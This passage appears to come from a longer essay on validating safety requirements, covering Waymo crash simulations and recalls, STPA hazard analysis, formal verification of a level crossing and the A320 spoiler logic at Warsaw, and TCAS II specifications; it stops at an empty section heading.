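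The researchers replaced one driver at a time with the software, either the initiator, whose unexpected move began the crash, or the responder, who had to react to it. A car that obeys the speed limit reaches a junction later than one that was speeding, so the software could avoid the collision through timing alone. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted its starting point so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. The other simulated driver took no evasive action. They ran each case five times and counted the worst result.

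As initiator, the software avoided all 52 collisions without hard braking or swerving. It did so mostly by driving normally, which meant stopping at red lights, waiting for a gap before turning and staying in its lane. Its results as responder were more mixed.

| Type of crash | Simulations as responder | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing or turning at a junction | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
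| Pedestrian | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Struck from behind | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The three unchanged collisions do not count much against the software, because the car was waiting at a red light and could do little to avoid being hit from behind. In the four less severe collisions, another vehicle turned left across the car's path at the last moment.

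These results are good, but the comparison with the original drivers overstates the software's advantage. The study included only fatal crashes, so every original driver had failed to avoid one. A different driver who was sober and attentive would also have avoided some of them. Waymo later ran a much fairer test, comparing its software with a model of a driver who always watches the road.

The simulations also used average sensor performance and mostly left out the surrounding traffic. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the system only narrowly avoided some junction crashes, and that slightly different speeds or positions could have changed the outcome. They warn against judging the system on such a small set, because its designers could end up fitting it to these particular crashes. Waymo considers adding any collision it finds to its larger collection of test scenarios. Once added,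 a crash is no longer a held-out case for the next version of the software.

For the 52 initiators, the formula above gives an upper bound of about 5.6%. This bound applies to how often the software would start the kinds of fatal crash that people start on roads like Chandler's, but not to crashes that only an automated car would start. Scanlon and colleagues note that an automated system may fail in different ways from a human driver.

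### A crash that human records would not suggest

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, which is sensible after most collisions. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month, and in November the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision.

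Human drivers have dragged people too, usually because they were fleeing or hadn't noticed. Even with a complete archive of those crashes, an engineer would have had little reason to write a requirement about a car that starts moving again for safety reasons. The Chandler study would not have revealed this problem either, because Scanlon and colleagues calculated severity from the first impact, so their scores would have excluded anything the car did after it stopped.

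### Near misses and ordinary days

A rule that keeps the barriers down permanently would have prevented every collision in the archive. To see that it would also stop all road traffic from crossing, the engineer needs to test it against a day when nothing went wrong.

She can test her rule on the log of an ordinary Friday. Suppose the log shows trains alternating between the two tracks during the evening rush, each reaching its detector just before the previous one has cleared the crossing. Under the new rule the barriers would stay down for 11 minutes and drivers would start to weave round them, which would raise the risk of a different kind of collision from the one the rule prevents.

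False alarms also show up only in normal operation. For example, an aircraft might be required to measure its control surfaces before every take-off and warn the crew of a fault. If one take-off in a million involves a real fault, and the sensors give a false warning on one in a thousand, crews would get about 1,000 false warnings for every real one. They would soon stop believing the warnings, even if the system detected every fault in the accident archive.

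To use a near miss as a test, someone has to work out how it would have ended. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo did this when a trained operator took over from the software. Engineers gave the software the car's position and speed from just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulated what it would have done next. The software failed the test if the simulated car would have touched anyone on the recording, even though nobody was actually hurt.

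The recording shows how other people reacted to the car as the operator drove it. If the software would have driven differently, they might have reacted differently, so Waymo has to model their behaviour in some cases. Each simulation used the software version that was on the car that day, so the results mostly describe how the system drove in 2019.

### Generated situations

Simulation can produce far more situations than any archive contains. The engineer starts from a past collision and varies the speeds, distances and timings. At the crossing, the detector is 900 metres away, and the road is clear 22 seconds after its signal. If she simulates trains at every speed up to 45 metres a second, collisions become possible above 900 / 22, or about 41 metres a second. No train on the line may ever have gone that fast. When a requirement fails this kind of test, the engineer learns the range of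 conditions in which it isn't enough, which is more informative than a single bad case because it shows where the danger begins.

She will find that region only if she thinks to vary the trains' speed and the simulator includes whatever goes wrong. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) criticizes some earlier methods for ignoring how well a car perceives its surroundings, or for making one crude correction for it. A simulated car that always knows where the pedestrian is can't fail the way the Cruise robotaxi did. Track tests avoid this problem, but they take too long to run in large numbers for every software release. Aviation has relied heavily on simulated encounters between aircraft to test collision avoidance.

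Newer generators are designed to simulate crashes more realistically. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors for Autonomous Vehicle Safety Evaluation* (2026) introduces CrashSim, which produces crashes in four stages: a driver forms an intention, notices the risk, reacts and collides. The paper measures how closely CrashSim's mix of 16 crash types matches the mix in real crashes, and reports that CrashSim reproduces the stages of a real crash more faithfully than competing methods. This helps in testing how a car responds to human drivers. But a generator that perfectly matched the crash record would never produce an unrecorded type of crash.

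According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo believes that neither simulation nor real driving is enough by itself to decide whether a system is ready.

### A second team

The tests so far examine a requirement that one team wrote. Another test is to have a second team work out its own requirements for the same system without seeing the first team's list. If the second team finds a hazard that the first team missed, the first list has failed the test.

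The overlap between the lists also gives a rough idea of how much both teams missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake: they mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose the first team finds 20 hazards, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is

20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 hazards, so about two are still missing. If only five hazards were on both lists, the estimate would be 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The teams would have found 30 and probably missed about 30 more.

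The estimate assumes that the two teams overlook things independently, but teams with the same training tend to overlook the same things. Their lists then overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar effect in programs in 1986. They had students at two universities separately write 27 programs from one specification, then ran each program on a million test inputs. Most of the programs rarely failed, but different programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance.

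Agreement between teams is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, particularly if both have read the same accident reports. The second team will be more useful if it starts from something other than those reports.

### Starting from the system instead of the cases

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a model of the system. Leveson developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the theory that accidents result from inadequate control, whether or not any part breaks. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps, which a second team could apply to the crossing.

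The team first lists the losses and hazards. For the crossing, the loss is a collision, and the hazard is a road that is still open or occupied when a train arrives. The team then reverses the hazard to get the top-level requirement.

Next the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The computer commands the barrier motors, and the detectors report trains to the computer. A signaller can override the computer. Maintenance workers can disconnect a detector for repairs, so they belong in the diagram too.

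In the third step, the team asks how each command could be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four ways. The last applies only to commands that continue for some time, so suppose the motor runs only while the computer keeps sending the signal to lower.

| How the command to lower could be unsafe | At the crossing | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The computer doesn't give it | A train approaches and the barriers stay up. | The computer shall give the command whenever a train passes the first detector. |
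| The computer gives it when it is dangerous | The barriers come down with a long lorry between them and trap it. | The computer shall not close the exit while a vehicle is between the barriers. |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It comes more than 10 seconds after the detector's signal. | The computer shall give the command within 10 seconds of the signal. |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The signal ends after 5 of the 8 seconds that the barriers need. | The computer shall keep the signal on until a sensor shows that the barriers are down. |

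The 10-second limit comes from the earlier figures. A train takes 30 seconds to arrive, the barriers take 8 seconds to close, and anyone between them needs up to 12 seconds to get out, which leaves 30 − 8 − 12 = 10 seconds.

The first two requirements conflict when a train is coming and a lorry is on the crossing. The railway needs a way to detect the lorry and stop the train, because better barrier timing won't resolve the conflict. An engineer who had read only about second-train collisions might not have considered this.

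In the fourth step the team looks for loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could arise. The computer might register the track as clear because rust on the rails has stopped the detector from working, or because a maintenance worker forgot to reconnect it. The team also considers safe commands that fail to take effect, for instance because of a cut cable. Each scenario leads to a new requirement, a design change or a test.

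Repeating the same procedure for the other commands takes a lot of work. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe versions of them and 320 loss scenarios. They built a tool in which a language model drafts these for an engineer to check. The check matters because two earlier evaluations they cite found that only about half of such drafts, or fewer, were correct.

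The team has needed no collision reports, but it has needed to know that long lorries use the road. If it had drawn a crossing with one track, its results would not have included the second train. STPA requires people to ask when each command would be dangerous, but they still have to think of the answer. It is easy now to write that the Cruise robotaxi's command to pull over is dangerous when someone is under the car, but a team that asked the question in 2022 might have answered only that it is dangerous to pull over into traffic.

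Much of the evidence that STPA finds more than other methods comes from the people who developed it. In their *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and Thomas write that in comparisons it found everything the older methods did, and more. They add that in some cases the analysts had not been told about a past accident, and only STPA found its cause. This is a held-out test of a whole method and probably the best kind of evidence for it. But a few successes leave a wide margin of error, as the 12 accidents did. Sulaman and colleagues (2019), however, applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis, an older method that goes through the ways each part can fail, to the same collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results.

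The results of such comparisons depend on the analysts as well as the method. If a good team uses STPA and a weaker team uses another method, STPA will look better than it is. A fair comparison would have several teams use each method on the same design, and would test every list against accidents that none of the teams knew about.

### After deployment

Once the system is in use, the engineer can compare her requirement with what happens. No earlier test combines the real machine, the real surroundings and people who have become used to both. But a failure at this stage may injure someone, so monitoring should also detect hazards that have not yet hurt anyone.

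Waymo's school bus recall began with such an event. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, gives the cause. The software had features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that became widespread in mid-September changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and move the car forward to make room.

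Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, so an engineer could have learned about the hazard from records of their driving. She would not have learned from those records about this cause, a conflict between two reasonable requirements. Using STPA, she would at least have had to ask when the command to move out of a bus's way is dangerous.

Waymo's own monitoring picked up the September event, but the company only later recognized it as the first of its kind. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. By then it knew of 12 police citations linked to the behaviour, but no collisions.

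Waymo had validated the correction before releasing it, but on 12 January 2026 one of its cars passed another school bus, in Austin, Texas. The NTSB published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

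The recall had addressed software that prioritized moving out of the way over staying put. In Austin the hazard recurred, apparently from a different cause, a person's wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, into 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The hazard therefore outlasted the correction, but this doesn't prove that the correction was useless. Waymo finished installing it only about eight weeks after the first known event, so there was much more time for incidents afterwards, and people were looking for them. Waymo told reporters that it had made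 significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Crash rates give a broader view and can look very different. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that Waymo, when it announced the recall, said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if the figure is right, it averages over all pedestrians and all streets, and a fleet can have a low average while being unusually dangerous around school buses.

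Evidence about the worst accidents takes much longer to collect. Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles in 2019 without a severe collision. By the same reasoning as for the 12 held-out accidents, the true rate could still be as high as about one severe collision every 2 million miles. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that it would take more than 10 billion miles to establish whether automated cars prevent deaths. The software will change many times before any fleet has driven that far, and miles driven before an update may not show how the new version behaves. Waymo's cars had features to avoid blocking buses long before September 2025, but the problem of cars driving on while a bus had its stop arm out appeared only with the new release.

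## Writing and proving a formal specification

To write a formal specification, an engineer builds a model of the system and writes down the properties the system must have. She then gives both to a program that tries to prove each property. She can rerun the same proofs to check each new version of the software before anyone uses it.

### Checking a crossing with eight states

In a simple model of the two-track level crossing, each track is either occupied or empty and the barriers are either up or down, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. A track counts as occupied from when a train passes the track's first detector until the whole train has passed the second. The model leaves out the seconds the barriers take to move.

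Suppose the engineer's draft has two rules: the barriers go down when a train enters either track, and they go up when a train leaves either track. Before she proves anything, she works out what the rules require for every combination of inputs.

| A train enters | A train leaves | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Barriers down |
| No | Yes | Barriers up |
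| Yes | Yes | Barriers down and barriers up |

*Proving the Shalls* (Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl, 2003) calls a specification complete if it gives a result for every set of inputs, and consistent if it never gives two different results for the same inputs. The draft is incomplete because it gives no result when nothing happens, and inconsistent because it gives two when one train enters just as another leaves. The missing case matters because, although most programmers would leave the barriers where they are, the computer may have no record of their position after a power cut. The engineer decides that the barriers are initially up and both tracks empty, that the barriers stay where they are if nothing happens, and that "down" takes priority in any conflict.

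The specification is now complete and consistent, but it is still dangerous. To find that out, she writes down the property she wants:

AG((track 1 occupied or track 2 occupied) → barriers down)

This is a formula of temporal logic, which deals with how a system changes over time. AG means that whatever is in the brackets must be true in every state the system can reach, and the arrow means "implies". She gives the formula to a model checker, a program that searches the reachable states for one in which the formula is false. It finds one after three steps:

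1. A train enters track 1, and the barriers go down.
2. A train enters track 2, and the barriers stay down.
3. The train on track 1 leaves, and the barriers go up.

A sequence like this is a counterexample. This one is the second-train collision that the railway engineer learned about from an accident report, but the search found it without anyone being hit. It found the collision only because the model had two tracks, and the same controller passes when the model has one.

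The engineer changes the rule so that the barriers go up only when both tracks are empty. The system can then reach four of the eight states, and the property holds in all of them.

She could also use a theorem prover, which applies rules of logic to the specification instead of searching its states. The property is true at the start, because both tracks are empty. Every step leaves the barriers down unless all tracks are empty, so no step can make the property false. This argument works for any number of tracks. A model checker has to search a model with a particular number of tracks, and each extra track doubles the number of states. A station with 20 tracks has 2²¹ states, or about two million. But someone usually has to guide the theorem prover to the proof, which takes more skill than running a model checker.

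Neither tool supplies the properties to prove, so she has to get them from a source such as a hazard analysis, the written requirements or earlier accidents. The corrected controller satisfies its formula but can still trap a lorry between the barriers, because neither the formula nor the model includes lorries.

### 281 requirements for a flight guidance system

Miller and his colleagues, from the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota, tried the method on a flight guidance system. Such a system compares an aircraft's position, speed and attitude with what the pilots want, and calculates commands for the autopilot. They modelled the part that decides which modes are active, such as the one that holds a selected heading. The model had 41 inputs, 29 outputs and 16 linked state machines, and filled about 160 pages. It was as complex as a real system but did not describe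 a product in service. They wrote it in a descendant of the language used to specify TCAS II, the collision avoidance system on airliners.

Their requirements began as ordinary English sentences with the word "shall". At first they meant to check only the safety properties, which they identified through a hazard analysis and a fault tree analysis (a method that works backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could produce it). They soon noticed that they could translate all their other requirements too, most of them in a few minutes each. They ended up with 281 formulas, and an ordinary computer of the time checked them all in less than an hour. Engineers can repeat a check that short after every change to the model.

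Numbers such as altitude could make the model far too large to search, since an altitude between 0 and 50,000 feet could multiply the number of states by about 50,000. Miller and colleagues moved the few comparisons that used such numbers to another part of the specification and gave the model only the answer, true or false. This took a few hours, but it put the comparisons outside the part they were checking, so none of the 281 results would have revealed a wrong one.

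One requirement was that pressing the heading switch must select heading mode if that mode is not already on. The model checker produced two counterexamples. The system has two identical sides, one of which is usually a backup, and the backup side did not respond to the switch. The active side also did not respond if a more important event arrived at the same moment. The engineers decided that the model was correct and that the error was in the English requirement, so they added both exceptions to it.

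Other counterexamples were more serious, with two modes active when only one should be, or none when there had to be one. Many of these errors occurred only when several inputs changed at once, as when a pilot presses a switch just as the system picks up a navigation signal. Twenty-one inputs mattered for this, and since each either changes or doesn't, there are 2²¹ combinations (about two million) to consider from every state. The team had simulated the model throughout its development without finding these errors.

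An archive of past failures would probably not have revealed these errors either. A switch and a navigation signal are both routine, and they may never have coincided in the wrong way on any flight, but a search of the model covers that coincidence along with all the others.

The team fixed the problem by ranking the events and processing only the most important one in each step, except where the order made no difference. They write that without formal verification they could never have convinced themselves that the ranking was safe.

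They then used a theorem prover, PVS, to look for ways the system could confuse its pilots. One theorem was that pressing the flight director switch always turns the guidance cues on the display on or off. The proof got stuck on the case where the aircraft is flying too fast, because in the model the switch does nothing during an overspeed if the cues are already on. The team added this exception to the theorem, and PVS proved the new version in under ten seconds. Somebody who understands flying still has to decide whether a pilot should be able to turn the cues off during an overspeed.

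The work required mostly human time. Some of the PVS proofs took less than an hour to construct and others took days, but once constructed, most ran in under 20 seconds. A graduate student with no avionics experience did most of the proofs. The team also had to build the translators that turned the model into input for the two tools.

The study is good evidence that formal verification finds errors that simulation misses. It is weaker evidence about how many accidents the method prevents, because engineers' defensive programming habits might have caught some of these errors before they reached an aircraft. Regulators have at least accepted the method as a replacement for certain tests. The aviation software standard DO-178C, issued in late 2011, allows this, according to Moy, Ledinot and colleagues in *Testing or Formal Verification*.

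### Lufthansa 2904

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. For nine seconds after the first wheel touched down, the pilots could not use the spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) or the thrust reversers (which direct engine thrust forwards).

The aircraft's designers had good reason to lock these devices in some conditions. Reverse thrust is catastrophic in the air, as O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements* notes. So the computers released them only when sensors indicated that the aircraft had landed. The conditions are in Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). Let C₁ and C₂ mean that the shock absorbers on the left and right main landing gear are compressed, which takes a load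 of at least 6,300 kg on each. Let V₁ and V₂ mean that the left and right wheels are turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots. The specification S for the spoilers and the reversers is then:

spoilers extend ↔ spoilers selected and ((C₁ and C₂) or (V₁ and V₂))

reversers deploy ↔ reversers selected and (C₁ and C₂)

The double arrow means "if and only if". The commission doesn't set out the requirements behind this logic, but two reasonable ones for the spoilers would be:

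- **R1:** The spoilers extend only if the aircraft is on the ground.
- **R2:** If the aircraft is on the ground and the pilots have selected the spoilers, the spoilers extend.

Here "on the ground" means that at least one main wheel is rolling on the runway. S mentions only sensors, so a proof needs two domain assumptions to connect the sensors to the runway:

- **W1:** If (C₁ and C₂) or (V₁ and V₂), then the aircraft is on the ground.
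- **W2:** If the aircraft is on the ground, then (C₁ and C₂) or (V₁ and V₂).

If the spoilers have extended, S implies that one of the sensor conditions is true, and W1 then implies that the aircraft is on the ground, which proves R1. If the aircraft is on the ground and the pilots have selected the spoilers, W2 implies that one of the sensor conditions is true, and S then implies that the spoilers extend, which proves R2. A theorem prover would accept this second proof immediately.

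At Warsaw, W2 was false for nine seconds.

| Time | Distance from the start of the runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | The right main gear touches down. |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | The nose gear touches down. |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | The pilots select full reverse thrust. |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | The left shock absorber compresses. |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | The spoilers are fully extended. |
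| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | The engines reach full reverse thrust. |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | The aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots. |

The wheel brakes had a separate activation condition and began to work about four seconds after the left shock absorber compressed. By the time the computers registered a landing, the aircraft had used more than half the runway.

Nothing in the accident contradicts S or the proof. O'Reilly reports that the inquiry showed the braking software had operated according to its specification. The commission itself made the narrower findings that the aircraft was serviceable and that its logic ruled out immediate use of the spoilers and reversers. Either way, a better proof of the same theorem would not have helped, because one of its premises was false.

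### Why the assumption failed

Clive Leyman, who had been responsible for the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, modelled the landing. His *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) estimates how much of the aircraft's weight the wings were still carrying.

| Airspeed | Carried by the wings | Left on the wheels |
|---|---|---|
| 152 knots | 51.5 tonnes | 7.3 tonnes |
| 143 knots | 45.6 tonnes | 13.2 tonnes |
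| 136 knots | 41.2 tonnes | 17.6 tonnes |

To compress both shock absorbers, the wheels had to carry at least 12.6 tonnes, 6.3 for each absorber. The aircraft touched down at about 152 knots with just over half that weight on its wheels. It also landed on its right wheel, because the pilots were leaning into an expected crosswind. But Leyman calculates that even with level wings, the computers would not have released the brakes for about four seconds.

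The wheel-speed condition, an apparent backup, failed for much the same reasons. The worn tyres had so little weight on them that they slid over the water on the runway and did not spin up. An engineer who treated the two conditions as independent would have greatly overestimated the chance that at least one would be true.

Leyman found that the logic works up to 23 knots above normal approach speed. On this flight the aircraft was 29 knots above normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual let pilots add up to 20 knots if they expected sudden changes in the wind, and Airbus's own manual allowed 15. So W2 should have contained a speed limit. If the assumption had included "at up to 23 knots above normal approach speed", a reader could have compared 23 with Lufthansa's 20 and asked whether a 3-knot margin was enough in gusty weather. Leyman thinks it wasn't. The National Research Council's *Software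 for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends explicit claims of this kind because no system is dependable under all conditions.

The pilots had even less information. The operating manual says the spoilers extend "At MLG touch down" (MLG is the main landing gear). A pilot would take this to mean when the wheels meet the runway, but the computer extended the spoilers when it received a certain pattern of sensor readings. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin recommends that wherever a specification mentions a condition in the world, the writer add a separately named variable for what the machine senses, such as "sensed touchdown". The writer then has to state how the two are related, and W2 is that statement.

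Ladkin translated the manual's whole description of the brakes into state diagrams with an exact logical meaning. For every pair of states, he asked what would take the system from one to the other. The manual used several terms for one concept, left out brackets needed to show how "and" and "or" combine, and confused events with conditions. For example, "at touch down" could mean either being on the ground or the moment of landing. If a pilot pulls the engines back to idle two seconds after the wheels touch, the spoilers extend under the first reading but not the second. In Ladkin's revised diagram of the braking modes, two of the arrows are still labelled only with question marks.

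The accounts of the accident contain similar ambiguities. According to the commission, both wheels must be turning fast enough before the spoilers extend (V₁ and V₂), but according to Leyman, only one must be (V₁ or V₂). For the wheel brakes, the commission gives a threshold of 72 knots in one passage and 80% of a calculated reference speed in another. A reader can easily miss such differences in prose, but anyone who writes the formula has to choose between "and" and "or".

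### Changing the logic

On Leyman's figures, removing only the delay would have stopped the aircraft after about 2,745 metres, just short of the end of the runway. The A330 and A340, two larger Airbus models, allow braking when one main gear and the nose gear are on the ground. This weaker condition makes W2 easier to satisfy, but R1 then depends on a new version of W1, that one main gear and the nose gear never register a landing while the aircraft is flying.

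The commission also recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. With an override, the proof of R1 would also need the assumption that pilots never use it in the air. This is an expectation in van Lamsweerde's sense, because the machine can't enforce it. Formal specification helps by showing which assumption each design depends on, but engineers still have to decide which assumption they would rather trust.

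The logic may not have been the main cause of the accident. The commission attributed it to the decisions of the crew, who continued the landing with a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit when they could still have climbed away and tried again. According to Leyman, the aircraft would also have stopped in time at the speeds Lufthansa's manual allowed, or on a runway without standing water. Johnson and Holloway warn that it is often hard to tell whether a software failure began with the requirements or somewhere else in development. The claim that W2 was false at Warsaw doesn't depend on how much the logic contributed to the accident.

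### Bugs in verified software

The Warsaw proof is a reconstruction. Two groups of researchers have tested programs with real proofs and recorded where the remaining bugs were.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested C compilers, which translate C code into machine instructions. A bug in a compiler can make a correct program behave incorrectly. They wrote a tool that generates random C programs, compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers they tested was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original.

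The study found bugs in CompCert, but the ones that produced wrong code were in parts that the proof did not cover. After the developers fixed these, about six years of processor time spent on testing turned up no more wrong code, and CompCert was the only compiler in the study for which that was true. Another bug came from the formal description of the processor, which set no limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert generated a number that was too large, and the next program in the chain rejected it. The proof had relied on this incomplete description, much as the proof for the A320 relies on W2.

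*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that coordinate data across several computers. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the specifications, so the proofs were valid but established the wrong properties. The other two were in the verification tools. The study found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

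Both studies support the claim that proof works where people apply it. Neither shows that the proved parts are perfect, since testing can only sample a program's behaviour, and both studies examined versions that are now old. They are most useful as a guide to where to test. An engineer with limited time should concentrate on the boundary between the proved part and everything else, and reread the specification.

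### When language models write the specification

Proof has taken a lot of work, partly because people had to write so much of it by hand. Language models can now do some of this work for ordinary software. *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) reports an experiment with three models, DeepSeek, GPT-5 and OLMo3. Each had one attempt to annotate C programs from a benchmark with formal statements about what the code does. A verification tool, Frama-C, then tried to prove that the code satisfied these annotations, and succeeded for 83% to 95% of them, depending on the model. Simple rule-based programs were also reliable, especially on basic checks for runtime errors, but the language models wrote a wider range of annotations, including some about what a function was meant to compute.

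These are good results for a single attempt, but a high success rate doesn't show that the annotations are worth proving. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, a and b. A model might write:

result ≥ a and result ≥ b

Frama-C would prove that a correct function satisfies this annotation, but it would also prove it for a function that always returns the largest number the computer can store. To rule out the second function, the annotation also has to require that the result equals a or b. The experiment measured how many proofs succeeded, how often the tools timed out and how long they took, none of which would have shown that this condition was missing.

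A weak annotation is often easier to prove than a strong one, so a model that writes weak ones could score better. If a model works out the annotation from code that contains a mistake, it may describe the mistake accurately, and the proof will then confirm that the program does the wrong thing. One precaution is to run the verification on programs known to be wrong. If the function that always returns the largest possible number passes, the annotation is too weak.

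Beg and colleagues point out that English requirements contain unstated assumptions and that models can invent things. They propose a system in which failed proofs go back to the model for correction, while people review the annotations and can trace each one to the requirement it came from. They also propose searching collections of existing specifications and proofs for ones that fit a new program, because they expect similar programs to have similar specifications. Neither system exists yet in the form they describe.

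Reusing specifications in this way is case-based reasoning, and it has the same weakness. Such a search for Ariane 5's reused software would have returned the Ariane 4 specification as a nearly perfect match, even though its limit on horizontal speed was wrong for the new rocket.

As proof gets easier, the difficulty therefore probably shifts to stating the right property, although the experiment did not set out to test this. Miller and colleagues were close to that position in 2003, when the computer checked all 281 formulas in less than an hour and the engineers kept going back to rewrite the English requirements. A language model can do some of this rewriting and suggest properties that nobody had thought of. An engineer can accept or reject these suggestions much faster than she could have come up with them.

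W2 would be harder to obtain this way, because annotations on a program describe the program's own variables. A language model given the A320's spoiler code could have written S correctly, and Frama-C could have proved it, without either tool having any information about wet runways, worn tyres or the 20 extra knots in Lufthansa's manual.

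## Both methods applied to aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers have analysed the formal specification of the collision avoidance system on airliners, and others have monitored its performance in flight for years. In 2000 analysts predicted a fault in one version of its logic, but two serious accidents happened before anyone repaired it. The history is documented well enough to check which of the two methods covered the faulty logic.

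### How TCAS II works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, works independently of air traffic control. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, which report altitude by radio. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS gives a warning that helps the crew look for it. If a collision threatens, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". The calculation of the advisory assumes that a crew starts to respond within five seconds, accelerates at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity and settles at a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute.

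Sometimes an advisory becomes wrong, usually because one crew ignores it or does the opposite. A reversal then changes "climb" to "descend" in one aircraft and "descend" to "climb" in the other. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, reports that version 6.04a could reverse an advisory only against an aircraft without TCAS. Version 7.0 added reversals between two aircraft equipped with TCAS.

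### The formal specification and its analyses

For years the main description of the TCAS II logic was pseudocode, which resembles a program and mixes what the system must do with how to calculate it. In the early 1990s Nancy Leveson's group, then at the University of California, Irvine, worked backwards from the pseudocode to a formal specification in a new language, the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML). The FAA adopted the specification.

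RSML describes the system as a set of states, with tables that give the conditions for moving between them. The table below is a simplified reconstruction, in RSML's style, of version 7.0's rule for reversals between two TCAS aircraft. It leaves out encounters in which the advisories require the aircraft to cross altitudes.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| This aircraft's advisory is to descend | True | False |
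| This aircraft is at least 100 feet above the other | True | Either |
| This aircraft is at least 100 feet below the other | Either | True |

The condition holds if every entry in at least one column matches the situation. For example, an aircraft with a "descend" advisory can receive a reversal only if it is at least 100 feet above the other aircraft.

In *Completeness and Consistency in Hierarchical State-Based Requirements* (1996), Mats Heimdahl and Leveson automatically checked TCAS II tables for missing and conflicting cases. They worked directly on the tables, which avoided searching all the states of a very large system but produced some false alarms. For example, a tool that treats "above 1,000 feet" and "below 500 feet" as unrelated conditions will report a conflict when both are true, although no aircraft can meet both at once.

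The reversal rule above would pass such a check because it gives one answer for every situation. If neither column matches, the answer is to keep the current advisory, but this may kill everyone on board if two aircraft are descending together at the same altitude.

In *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (1998), William Chan, Richard Anderson and colleagues translated part of the RSML specification into a model checker's input language and tested several properties. They found violations, including inputs for which more than one transition applied. To keep the search manageable, they concentrated on the part describing the aircraft that carries the equipment and greatly simplified the part describing the other aircraft.

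The fault in version 7.0's reversals between TCAS aircraft is not evidence for or against formal analysis, because neither analysis could have found it. Chan and colleagues used a March 1993 specification of version 6.00, written before such reversals existed. Heimdahl and Leveson published in June 1996, about a year and a half before the standard for version 7.0 appeared.

### A fault predicted before the accidents

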